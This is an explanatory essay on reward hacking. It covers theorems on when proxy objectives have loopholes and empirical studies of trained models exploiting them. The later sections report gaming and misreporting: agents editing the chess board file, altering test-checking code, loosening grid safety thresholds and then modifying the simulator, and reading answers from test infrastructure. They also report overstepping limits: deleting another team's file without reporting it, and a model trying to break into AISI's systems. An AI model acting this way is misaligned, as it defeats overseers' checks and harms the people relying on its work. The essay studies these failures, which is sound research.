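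We can find such a proxy by gradually turning the true-value arrow until it points the opposite way. The ranking starts out correct and ends up completely reversed. Because the list of policies is finite, there is a first point where the ranking changes, and at that point two policies tie before they swap places. Stopping there gives a proxy with a new tie and no reversals. In the three-action example, with no gambling allowed, raising B's score from 9 to 10 makes it tie with A and leaves both above C.

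The theorem as first published needed a small correction. It required only that at least two policies in the list have different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that the theorem fails if all the visit counts lie on a single straight line. The simplest case is a list of two policies. If true value ranks a above b, a non-trivial proxy either agrees completely or reverses them. The same thing happens with a longer list of gambles between A and C, because every objective ranks them in order of the chance of A, in the opposite order, or all the same. The theorem therefore needs the visit counts to be *non-collinear*, meaning not all on one line, which is true of most realistic lists.

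A *simplification* is an unhackable proxy that may turn true value's strict preferences into ties but must keep all of its existing ties. Simplifications are hard to construct because making some policies tie can force others to tie too. Suppose a robot earns a separate reward for cleaning each of three rooms, and its owner decides that the attic doesn't matter once the bedroom and kitchen are clean. The only way to write this into the rewards is to set the attic's reward to zero, but then the attic doesn't matter when the other rooms are dirty either. In a world with two situations and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that making three of the four non-random policies tie always makes the fourth tie with them.

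The cleaning robot also shows how little a designer can safely leave out.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No loophole |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Loophole: cleaning the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No loophole |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Loophole: cleaning the attic and bedroom beats cleaning the kitchen |

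Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. This is hard to satisfy when the objective is a household chore and the omissions include the household's safety. Even the safe cases stop being safe once the robot can randomise. In the first row, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic half the time above always cleaning the kitchen, although always cleaning the kitchen is worth twice as much.

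Real systems often randomise. Chatbots usually choose each word at random from a list of weighted candidates. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so the number of policies is still finite, but this helps very little. If the system in the three-action example can set its probabilities only in steps of 10%, B's proxy score can be anywhere from about 8.89 to 10 without creating a loophole. With steps of 1%, the score has to be between about 8.99 and 9.01. In a later post with nearly the same title as the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse calls the finite result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because it relies on changing the true objective only slightly.

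### Does a narrow task need an objective that covers everything?

Designers usually want to give a system a narrow task, such as cleaning a house, without describing everything else they care about. If true value includes everything the owner cares about, the theorem implies that a cleaning objective will have loopholes however carefully it is written. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk hacking, and that encoding them may be intractable. They suggest considering methods that don't simply maximise a reward, such as imitating people. They also recommend that developers who use learned rewards train a policy with them in a controlled setting and check it before deployment.

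However, many of these loopholes are irrelevant. A dishwashing robot's objective ranks washing one more plate above solving climate change. Solving climate change has more true value, so this is a loophole. But the robot would never solve climate change anyway, so nobody loses anything when it washes the plate. Skalse and colleagues use a similar example and admit that their definition is "arguably too strict". Laidlaw and colleagues call that definition "clearly too restrictive".

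The strict definition makes no assumption about which policies training will produce, because nobody can reliably predict them. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and so far outperformed earlier methods that it broke the simulator. A list of policies that today's system could reach may be out of date for its successor. They also worry about simple behaviours that the proxy underrates. These could appear early in training, while score and true value are rising together, and developers might then trust a proxy that later leads the system away from those behaviours.

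A proxy can have loopholes that ordinary optimisation never uses. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained policies in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. They made proxies of varying quality by blending a randomly drawn true reward with another random reward. By the theorem, almost all of these imperfect proxies have loopholes under the strict definition, but only 19.3% of the experiments showed true value falling at any point as optimisation pressure increased. That figure isn't an estimate for real systems, whose proxies aren't random blends.

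The arrows explain the difference. Optimisation moves a policy roughly in the proxy's direction, which raises true value as long as the angle between the arrows is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible, for example when some action's probability hits zero, and has to move along that edge, which may lower true value. In the three-action example, where the angle is 50 degrees, true value never falls. The junction's arrows are 97 degrees apart, so true value began to fall as soon as there was any optimisation pressure. Karwowski and colleagues use a limit on the angle to calculate when to stop optimising before true value can fall.

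Both readings are right, but they answer different questions. The theorem shows that if a system can randomise, designers can't make a narrow objective free of loopholes by leaving things out. It doesn't show how large the loopholes are or how likely a system is to find them, and a designer needs to know both to judge whether a particular proxy is safe.

### Weaker tests

One of several proposed ways to relax the definition is to ignore small mistakes. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a loophole only if it lowers true value by more than some tolerance ε, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adopts a similar tolerance for errors in a system's model of the world. By the same reasoning as in the one-line guarantee, a proxy is free of loopholes in this relaxed sense if it never differs from true value by more than ε/2.

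Another proposal is to count how many pairs of policies the proxy misranks, ideally weighted by the chance that training will encounter them. The angle θ gives a crude version of this count. A small change to a policy in a uniformly random direction has a θ/180 chance of raising the proxy while lowering the true value, or the reverse. That chance is 28% in the three-action example and 54% at the junction. But optimisation doesn't move in random directions, so a realistic count needs a theory of how training works.

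A third approach judges only the policy that the system ends up with, rather than pairs. Its *shortfall* is the best achievable true value minus the true value it reaches. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* studies cases where a learned objective is accurate on its training data but the policy that maximises it has a large shortfall. Laidlaw and colleagues instead ask whether that policy does worse than a base policy.

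Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that neither the existence of a loophole nor the size of a shortfall shows whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. They compare the outcome with the baseline of not deploying the system and with the *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a world whose condition has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, this could be a world of randomly placed blocks. An outcome is *η-catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, if it falls at least that fraction of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value. In their grid example the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a system that delivers 5 does harm but loses only about 36% of the baseline value. The measure makes sense only if the baseline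 is above the orthogonal value, which they expect in realistic cases.

These tests can give different results for the same proxy. The table shows the results of some of them for the three-action example, first with all three actions available and then with only the pill (B) and the operation (the coin flip between A and C).

| Test | A, B or C | Pill or operation |
|---|---|---|
| No loopholes | Fails | Fails |
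| No loophole costs more than ε | Fails if ε is below 8 | Fails if ε is below 4 |
| True value never falls as pressure rises | Passes | Fails |
| Small shortfall | Passes: 0 | Fails: 4 |
| No worse than always choosing B | Passes: 10 against 9 | Fails: 5 against 9 |

In the second row, a gamble with slightly more than a 10% chance of A scores higher than B, though its true value is only about 1. This may be surprising, since tolerating small mistakes was supposed to make the test easier, but this loophole is very large. It is harmless only because a better-scoring action is available.

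The last three tests match common sense in the first column, where the system does what people want. But each gives a different result when A is no longer available for certain, even though the proxy is unchanged. Anyone who relies on a weaker test therefore has to know which options the system will have, as well as how it optimises. A proxy that scored B at 9 would pass every test in both columns.

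## How much value can a small error in the objective destroy?

In the choice between the pill and the operation, the proxy had one score wrong, and that error destroyed four of the nine available units of value. Other errors destroy almost no value. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives an example of a very harmful error and a nearly harmless one. Putting a minus sign in front of a correct objective changes one symbol, but a strong optimiser will then produce the worst possible outcome. A slight change to a smooth, bowl-shaped objective usually has only a slight effect.

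A small error in the objective can destroy anywhere from a small fixed amount of value to all of it, depending on the kind of error. The objective may leave out one thing that people care about, be wrong in only a few situations, give the right goals the wrong weights, or be slightly off everywhere.

### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several features of the world but mentions only some of them in the proxy. They make four main assumptions:

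- True value rises whenever any feature rises and the others stay the same. The proxy rises in the same way with each feature it mentions.
- Every feature uses up resources, and the budget is limited.
- Each feature has a lowest possible level.
- The system eventually gets the proxy score as high as the budget allows.

If the system settles in a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above that level, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy score. Spending those resources on a feature that the proxy includes would raise the score, so the system would not yet have reached the highest score.

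Their main example is a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. To represent users' limited attention, the model requires the squares of the four features to add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total value of 20. Suppose the service starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6.5 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 17. Moving towards 5 of each raises both the proxy score and true value. But the proxy score is highest with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, which lowers the total to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the example, true value ended below its starting level whichever two features the proxy included.

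In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom proved that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy, as *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) recounts. The paper applies this reasoning to AI systems and argues that the problem grows without limit as systems gain more tools, because the ways to do a job badly increase with the number of tool combinations, while developers add checks for one tool at a time. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. But the paper assumes this growth as an axiom, and many of the combinations may not matter to anyone.

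A fall from 17 to 14.1 isn't a catastrophe. For unlimited losses, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition, called *compactness*. It requires that, for every level of true value, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded when we ignore the features' lower limits. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that are either infeasible or bad.

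They proved that this condition holds exactly when leaving any feature out of the proxy can drive true value arbitrarily low. Here, "arbitrarily low" means that for every incomplete proxy and every level of true value, optimisation pushes true value to that level or below, provided the lowest possible level of an unmentioned feature is low enough.

Neth gives a simple example with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget requires

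2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature therefore doubles the resources it uses. If y could fall as low as −100, the system would push it there, because that frees a tiny amount of resources for x. But x can never exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32, so true value would fall to about −95.7, and the loss would be unlimited if y had no minimum.

Compactness fails in another of Neth's examples, where the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up one unit of x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Optimizing the proxy therefore increases true value, even though the proxy leaves out x.

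The difference is that the first example has diminishing returns. Each unit of resources increases a feature by less as the feature grows, so the trade eventually becomes a bad one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such diminishing returns are enough for compactness under some technical conditions, such as each feature contributing separately to both value and cost.

### When does the neglect do harm?

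Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't show that the proxy causes any harm in the actual world, where the lowest possible levels may not be very low. Suppose neither x nor y can fall below zero. The table shows a system that starts at (3, 3) and raises x without reducing y for as long as it can.

| Stage | x (proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
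| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Later | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Near the end | 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Highest proxy score | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first, then falls below where it started. Most of the damage comes at the end, when gaining the last quarter of a unit of x reduces y by two units.

If the system starts at (2, 2) instead, true value begins at 4 and also ends at 4.25, so maximising the proxy makes the world slightly better. Compactness holds in both cases, because they have the same budget and true value function. True value doesn't fall in the second case because y can't go below zero.

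Compactness is too strong a condition because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, and optimizing the proxy still leads to the same outcome. But because value is now bounded, compactness fails and the loss can't be unlimited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which guarantees unlimited loss, therefore no longer applies and can't explain the harm that remains.

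Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest achievable true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lowest level.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its lowest level now, and every achievable state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest level. The system therefore misses the best achievable outcome if Minimal Balance holds, and eventually makes things worse than they were at the start if Actual Balance holds. In the example, the best state has about 3.32 of each feature, so Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state without y is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

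These conditions also require less agreement about value than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than which others. Compactness depends on how far apart the states are in value.

Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable true value minus the true value reached by maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the present state minus the true value reached by maximising the proxy.

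| Start | Starting value | Final value | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

Neth uses the ideal loss to decide when a better objective is worth pursuing. If finding and maximising true value uses up c units of value, doing so beats maximising the proxy whenever c is below 2.40. But at (3, 3), doing nothing is also an option. The best state is worth only 0.64 more than (3, 3), so if c is above 0.64, doing nothing is better than either.

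Actual Balance seems plausible in some cases. Neth imagines a university department that counts publications. This improves its research at first, but eventually the department floods journals with variations of the same paper. No number of papers would make up for the research having no significance at all, so the condition seems to hold. It also seems to hold for things like breathable air, if a system is powerful enough to use them up. But a dishwashing robot can't drive air quality to its lowest level, so those states aren't achievable and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

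The theorem also describes only where the process ends. As Neth acknowledges, it doesn't show how soon true value starts to fall, which would require assumptions about the route the system takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, updating the proxy during the process can prevent the loss.

The argument also covers some proxies that measure something other than what people care about. Suppose people care only about x, but the proxy is y because the two have usually gone together. The system then drives x to its lowest level for the same reason as before. This is one reason correlations break down under optimisation. Once somebody increases one of the two features far enough, they compete for the same resources.

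### Wrong in only a few places

Listing every feature wouldn't remove the danger. Cross and colleagues consider a test of how closely a system's learned values match human ones, and work out how strict the test has to be to exclude a catastrophic proxy.

The first test applies to a world with N possible states. Human value and the system's proxy for it both lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy passes if the two differ in no more than a fraction β of the states. If no state is worth exactly 1 and some states are better than others, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β is at least 1/N.

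The proof has two cases. If β is below 1/N, no errors are allowed, so only a perfect copy of human values passes. If β is 1/N or more, one error is allowed, and that error can give the worst state a score of 1. Every other state scores less than 1, so a strong enough optimiser almost always produces the worst state.

The railway junction has two switches and four settings, so a test that allows errors in a quarter of the settings can pass the proxy that favours a crash. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. To reject a proxy that is wrong in only one setting, the test must allow errors in less than one setting in 1,024 with 10 switches, and less than one in a million with 20. Random testing doesn't help, because with N settings, the rule of three requires more than 3N error-free tests to show that the error rate is below 1/N, about three times as many as checking every setting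 once.

The threshold is less strict if some states are perfect, because a catastrophic proxy then has to lower the score of every perfect state as well as raise the score of the worst one. If M of the N states are perfect, and human value takes at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if β is at least (M + 1)/N. With 100 perfect states out of 1,024, the threshold is nearly 10%.

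This result is less reassuring than it looks, because Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic only if it goes wrong under every possible optimiser. Suppose sending both trains straight were worth 1.0 instead of 0.9. A proxy that is wrong only about the crash would then give both settings a score of 1.0. It wouldn't be catastrophic by their definition, because an optimiser could always choose the safe setting. But a strong Boltzmann optimiser that starts from a random choice of setting would crash the trains half the time.

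No test of this kind is strict enough when the world varies continuously, as real worlds do. In their second model, Cross and colleagues describe a state by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Human value and the proxy are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. The proxy passes the test if the probability that the two disagree by more than α in a randomly sampled state is less than β. They proved that for every human value function, and every α and β above zero, some catastrophic proxy passes.

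Their proof adds a thin spike at the worst state. Take a world with a single variable x, where true value is simply x, and a test that requires the proxy to be within 0.1 of true value on more than 99% of states. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with a perfect copy of true value, then raise all scores below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower all scores above 0.95 to 0.95. No score changes by more than 0.05.
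2. Within 0.003 of the worst state, x = 0, make the score climb steeply to 1.
3. Within 0.003 of some other state, such as x = 0.5, make the score drop steeply to 0. This step is there only because every proxy in the model has to reach 0 somewhere.

Disagreements larger than 0.1 occur only inside the two spikes, which cover 0.9% of the states, so the proxy passes. But its single highest-scoring state is x = 0, where true value is zero. Here is what happens when a Boltzmann optimiser, starting from a uniformly random state, maximises it:

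| Pressure k | Chance of landing in the spike at x = 0 | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.89 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.90 |
| 200 | 86% | 0.13 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.00 |

At the junction, true value fell from the start, but here it nearly doubles before it collapses. Someone who watched true value directly would have seen it only rise until the pressure reached about 50.

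Testing and optimising are both ways of searching for the spike. Someone who tested states at random would find a disagreement larger than 0.1 after about 130 tries on average. A system that tried states at random and kept the best-scoring one would need about 6,000 tries to find the top of the spike. A thinner spike lengthens both searches in the same proportion. The danger is therefore greatest when the system searches far more widely than its testers did, or is better at choosing where to search.

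The theorem has one exception, because it assumes that the testers spread their samples so that no single state has a positive chance of selection. If they knew the worst state and always tested it, a proxy couldn't favour exactly that state, but it could still favour a nearby one that is almost as bad.

### The right features in the wrong proportions

In their third model, Cross and colleagues assume that training has made the system's objective rise with every feature people care about, so the only possible error is in how it trades one feature against another. They imagine a restaurant run by an AI system that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Expensive ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals.

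Such a system always ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where raising one feature means lowering another, so it never wastes resources. But Cross and colleagues proved that for every point on the frontier, there is an objective that rises with every feature and is highest at exactly that point. In the restaurant, one of those points is serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction. The worst possible outcome is therefore the worst point on the frontier.

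The theorem allows the proportions to be wrong by any amount. To see how much value errors of different sizes destroy in Neth's two-feature example, we can give y a weight w, so that the proxy is x + wy. The correct weight is 1.

| Weight on y | x | y | True value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.40 | 3.24 | 6.64 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
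| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

A 10% error in the weight destroys almost no value, and halving the weight loses less than 3% of the achievable value. But if the weight is below about 0.053, the system allocates nothing to y, just as if the proxy had left y out. Including a feature in the objective therefore protects it only if its weight is large enough.

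Losing everything is harder in this model. In the example, the worst achievable state is (0, 0), which has a true value of 0, but optimizing a proxy that rises with both features can't lead there, because the system could always increase both. Total catastrophe requires an achievable state that is on the frontier but does not beat any other state in every respect. Cross and colleagues give the example of a diamond-shaped set of options, and consider such shapes possible but not very natural.

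### Slightly wrong everywhere

Small errors in the weights do little harm because of the guarantee given at the start. If the proxy is within ε of true value in every outcome, it is also within ε for every policy, because a policy's value is an average over outcomes. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best policy.

The bound can't be improved. If the best option is worth 0.9 and another is worth 0.8, a proxy with errors of 0.05 can score both at 0.85, and a system that picks the second loses 0.1, the full 2ε. A system whose choice scores γ below the highest score loses at most 2ε + γ, so more optimisation only improves the guarantee. With the spike, more optimisation made the outcome worse, even though that proxy was also within 0.05 of true value on more than 99% of states.

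Showing that the proxy is never off by more than ε is much harder than showing that it rarely is. A single bad state would make the first claim false, and testing other states can't rule one out. Testers can draw conclusions about untested states only if they know that scores can't change too abruptly. Suppose that when all the variables change by at most some amount, neither true value nor the proxy changes by more than that amount. Testers could then divide the range of each variable into ten parts and check the centre of every resulting box. If they found no disagreement, the proxy could be off by at most 0.1 anywhere. This requires 1,000 checks with three variables but 10^20 with 20, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion checks a second. Someone would also have to know the true value of each state checked.

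Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training adds its own errors, so a trained model falls short of even a perfect objective. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, the data are limited, and training stops before it finds the best solution available. They think the limited data matter most, because far more functions fit a finite set of examples than also behave correctly on other inputs. In their example, a vision model learns to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, and fails when an insect appears against another background.

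### Existence is not likelihood

Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce one. They acknowledge this and describe the spiky proxy in their proof as not particularly natural. They expect that most proxies that pass a strict test would match human values well.

The simplest way to get human values badly wrong is to flip the sign, but a flipped objective gives absurd scores to most states, so almost any test would catch it. A spike can escape the test, but specifying its location and width makes the objective more complicated. If training favours simple functions, as some evidence suggests, the errors that pass a strict test may be mostly harmless.

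However, some rare and harmful high-scoring states are easy to describe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding system that manages the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the system loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This makes a disastrous blackout much more likely. Very few random changes to the software would do this, but a competent programmer could quickly find one that does.

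We can turn these intuitions into a probability with a *simplicity prior*, which assigns higher probability to functions that shorter computer programs can produce. We can imagine feeding random bits to a computer as its program and recording how often each function comes out. But program length depends on the computer. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up post to Cross and colleagues' paper, shows that the choice of computer can make the probability of catastrophe almost anything.

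For example, suppose we modify an ordinary computer so that it ignores ten zeros at the start of a program and runs the rest as usual. If a program begins any other way, the computer outputs one particular catastrophic proxy. The modified computer can still run every program that the original could, once ten zeros are added to the front, so it is an equally valid basis for a simplicity prior. But random bits begin with ten zeros only once in 1,024 times, so the catastrophic proxy now has a probability of at least 99.9%. If the computer outputs a harmless proxy instead, the chance of a catastrophic one among those that pass the test falls to about 0.1% or less.

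Nobody would choose such a contrived computer, but excluding it requires a reason to prefer another, and appealing to simplicity would be circular. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses a standard reply, that people who start with different simplicity priors come to agree as they see more data. That works for predicting more data of the same kind, but it doesn't help much here. Two proxies that differ only in untested states fit the data equally well, so the data don't change their relative probabilities.

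A commenter on the follow-up post doubts that a simplicity prior is appropriate, because training data are massive and the learned function may be about as complicated as the data. The commenter thinks it is unsafe to assume otherwise when the possible result is catastrophe. To get a useful number, researchers would need to know which functions real training methods tend to produce, and that depends on the network and the data as well as on mathematics.

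Marklund and colleagues use a different method to study how likely a harmful outcome is, rather than only whether one is possible. They calculate how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain for a highly capable system to stay above a given level of safety on average. With less information, average safety falls below that level, although a particular proxy may still lead to a safe outcome by chance.

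The simplest version of their model has a long list of possible outcomes. Each is safe, with a value of 1, with probability q, and otherwise has a value of 0. Each is achievable with probability p, and the designer doesn't know in advance which ones are. If the system's expected true value is to be at least t, where t is above q, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

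bits of information about true value. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the safe outcome that the designer identifies may turn out to be impossible. The designer therefore needs to supply a long list of alternatives, about 1/p of them, before one is likely to be achievable.

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is achievable, and the system has to reach an expected value of 0.5. The bracket comes to about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues estimate a far larger figure for their coding system. Specifying a single outcome, a full record of everything the system will observe, might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem is the same in both cases, so whether the requirement is trivial or impossible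 depends on how rare safe and achievable outcomes are.

It also depends on the assumption that outcomes are unrelated, so that learning the value of one reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences aren't like that, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with equal values within each group and unrelated values between groups. They argue that this hardly reduces the information needed, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable. If a group instead contained 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the chance that at least one was achievable would be about one in a thousand, and the bound would be 1,000 times lower.

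Some of their results are less pessimistic. In their model, random behaviour is harmless because serious damage requires competence. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if the system optimises it weakly enough.

Maier and colleagues argue that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. They rely partly on a proof by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps are between the proxy and true value. If such gaps are rare enough, pushing the proxy further eventually becomes useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law. If the gaps are common, pushing further can become harmful, which is the strong form. Majka and El-Mhamdi later added a benign form, in which the proxy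 stops being informative among the highest scorers but true value still reaches its maximum. So when a proxy stops correlating with true value, that is a warning sign but does not show harm.

Maier and colleagues think the conditions for a good result are narrow and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. The claim about the breaking point is well supported, because in the spike example nothing in the proxy score or true value indicates the decline before it begins. The claim that the conditions are narrow is weaker, because it requires some way of counting the possible errors, and training doesn't make all errors equally likely.

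## How often do trained systems exploit loopholes in practice?

We can only learn how often training produces harmful proxies by measuring it. The best-known early experiment is Gao and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, because having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a proxy model on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot's answers for the proxy's score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With either method, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

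They measured optimisation pressure by *KL divergence*, which compares how likely the optimised system and the original are to give the same answers. It is 0 if nothing has changed and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. If d is its square root, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning roughly follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

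| KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 25 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.51 |

Whatever its constants are, the formula falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks. A developer who trains the system that far gets answers no better than the original system's.

Larger proxy models did better, in a fairly predictable way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits results for chatbots trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

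The loophole in Gao's experiment was in the grader. The chatbot never received the gold model's scores, so it had no information about what was intended. Since the gold model is only a stand-in for people, the experiment doesn't show where human approval would peak.

Learned graders still have such faults. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reward model that OpenAI trained to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them.

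### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Many of today's systems are agents that run commands and edit files, so they can do more damage than a chatbot that flatters its grader. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. That makes at least 125 runs per model.

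| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, so the loophole can be in the grader, the written task or the environment. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The loophole was in the written task, which covered freeing up space but not the other team's needs. An engineer would have understood what was meant, but the deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent did.

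The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise, but smaller gaps could be. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. By the rule of three, even 125 runs with no exploits would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4%, or about 11% if the five repeats of each scenario count as a single test.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that checks the work. These loopholes were mostly in the environment and the grader. Simple changes closed most of them and cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed as many tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, where an honest solution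 was harder to find.

### When only cheating can succeed

Some tests leave the model no honest way to succeed. The research group Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat by playing. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, while the older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The loophole was in the environment, because the models could edit the file that stored the board. The instruction to win didn't rule this out, but it is hard to read it as permission to edit the board.

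*When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models on an impossible sorting task in 24 scenarios with different threats, difficulties and prohibitions. The agents often hacked the tests that checked their work, even when the prompt forbade it. They also often admitted that their approach was dishonest, so at least in those runs they could tell what was intended.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally made a cybersecurity test impossible by misconfiguring it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt failed only because those systems were secure.

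These rates are not estimates for everyday use. The proxy in the three-action example did no harm until the certain cure became unavailable, and an impossible task likewise removes the best honest option. But real users also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it, and would want the system to report failure.

### Did the systems know what was wanted?

In Hoang's chess games, a clearer prompt stopped the use of the engine. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested the same remedy on a larger scale, with 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for 1,518 runs in total. Loopholes in the environment let models find published solutions online or read the answer from the testing infrastructure. Under the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the rate to 26.1%.

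The other prompts told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and the harshest one listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. With these explicit rules, the share of runs with cheating fell by about three-quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%, which suggests that much of the problem was in how the tasks were written. The remaining cheating is harder to attribute to unclear instructions, since eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the harshest prompt and four cheated more when warned. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure.

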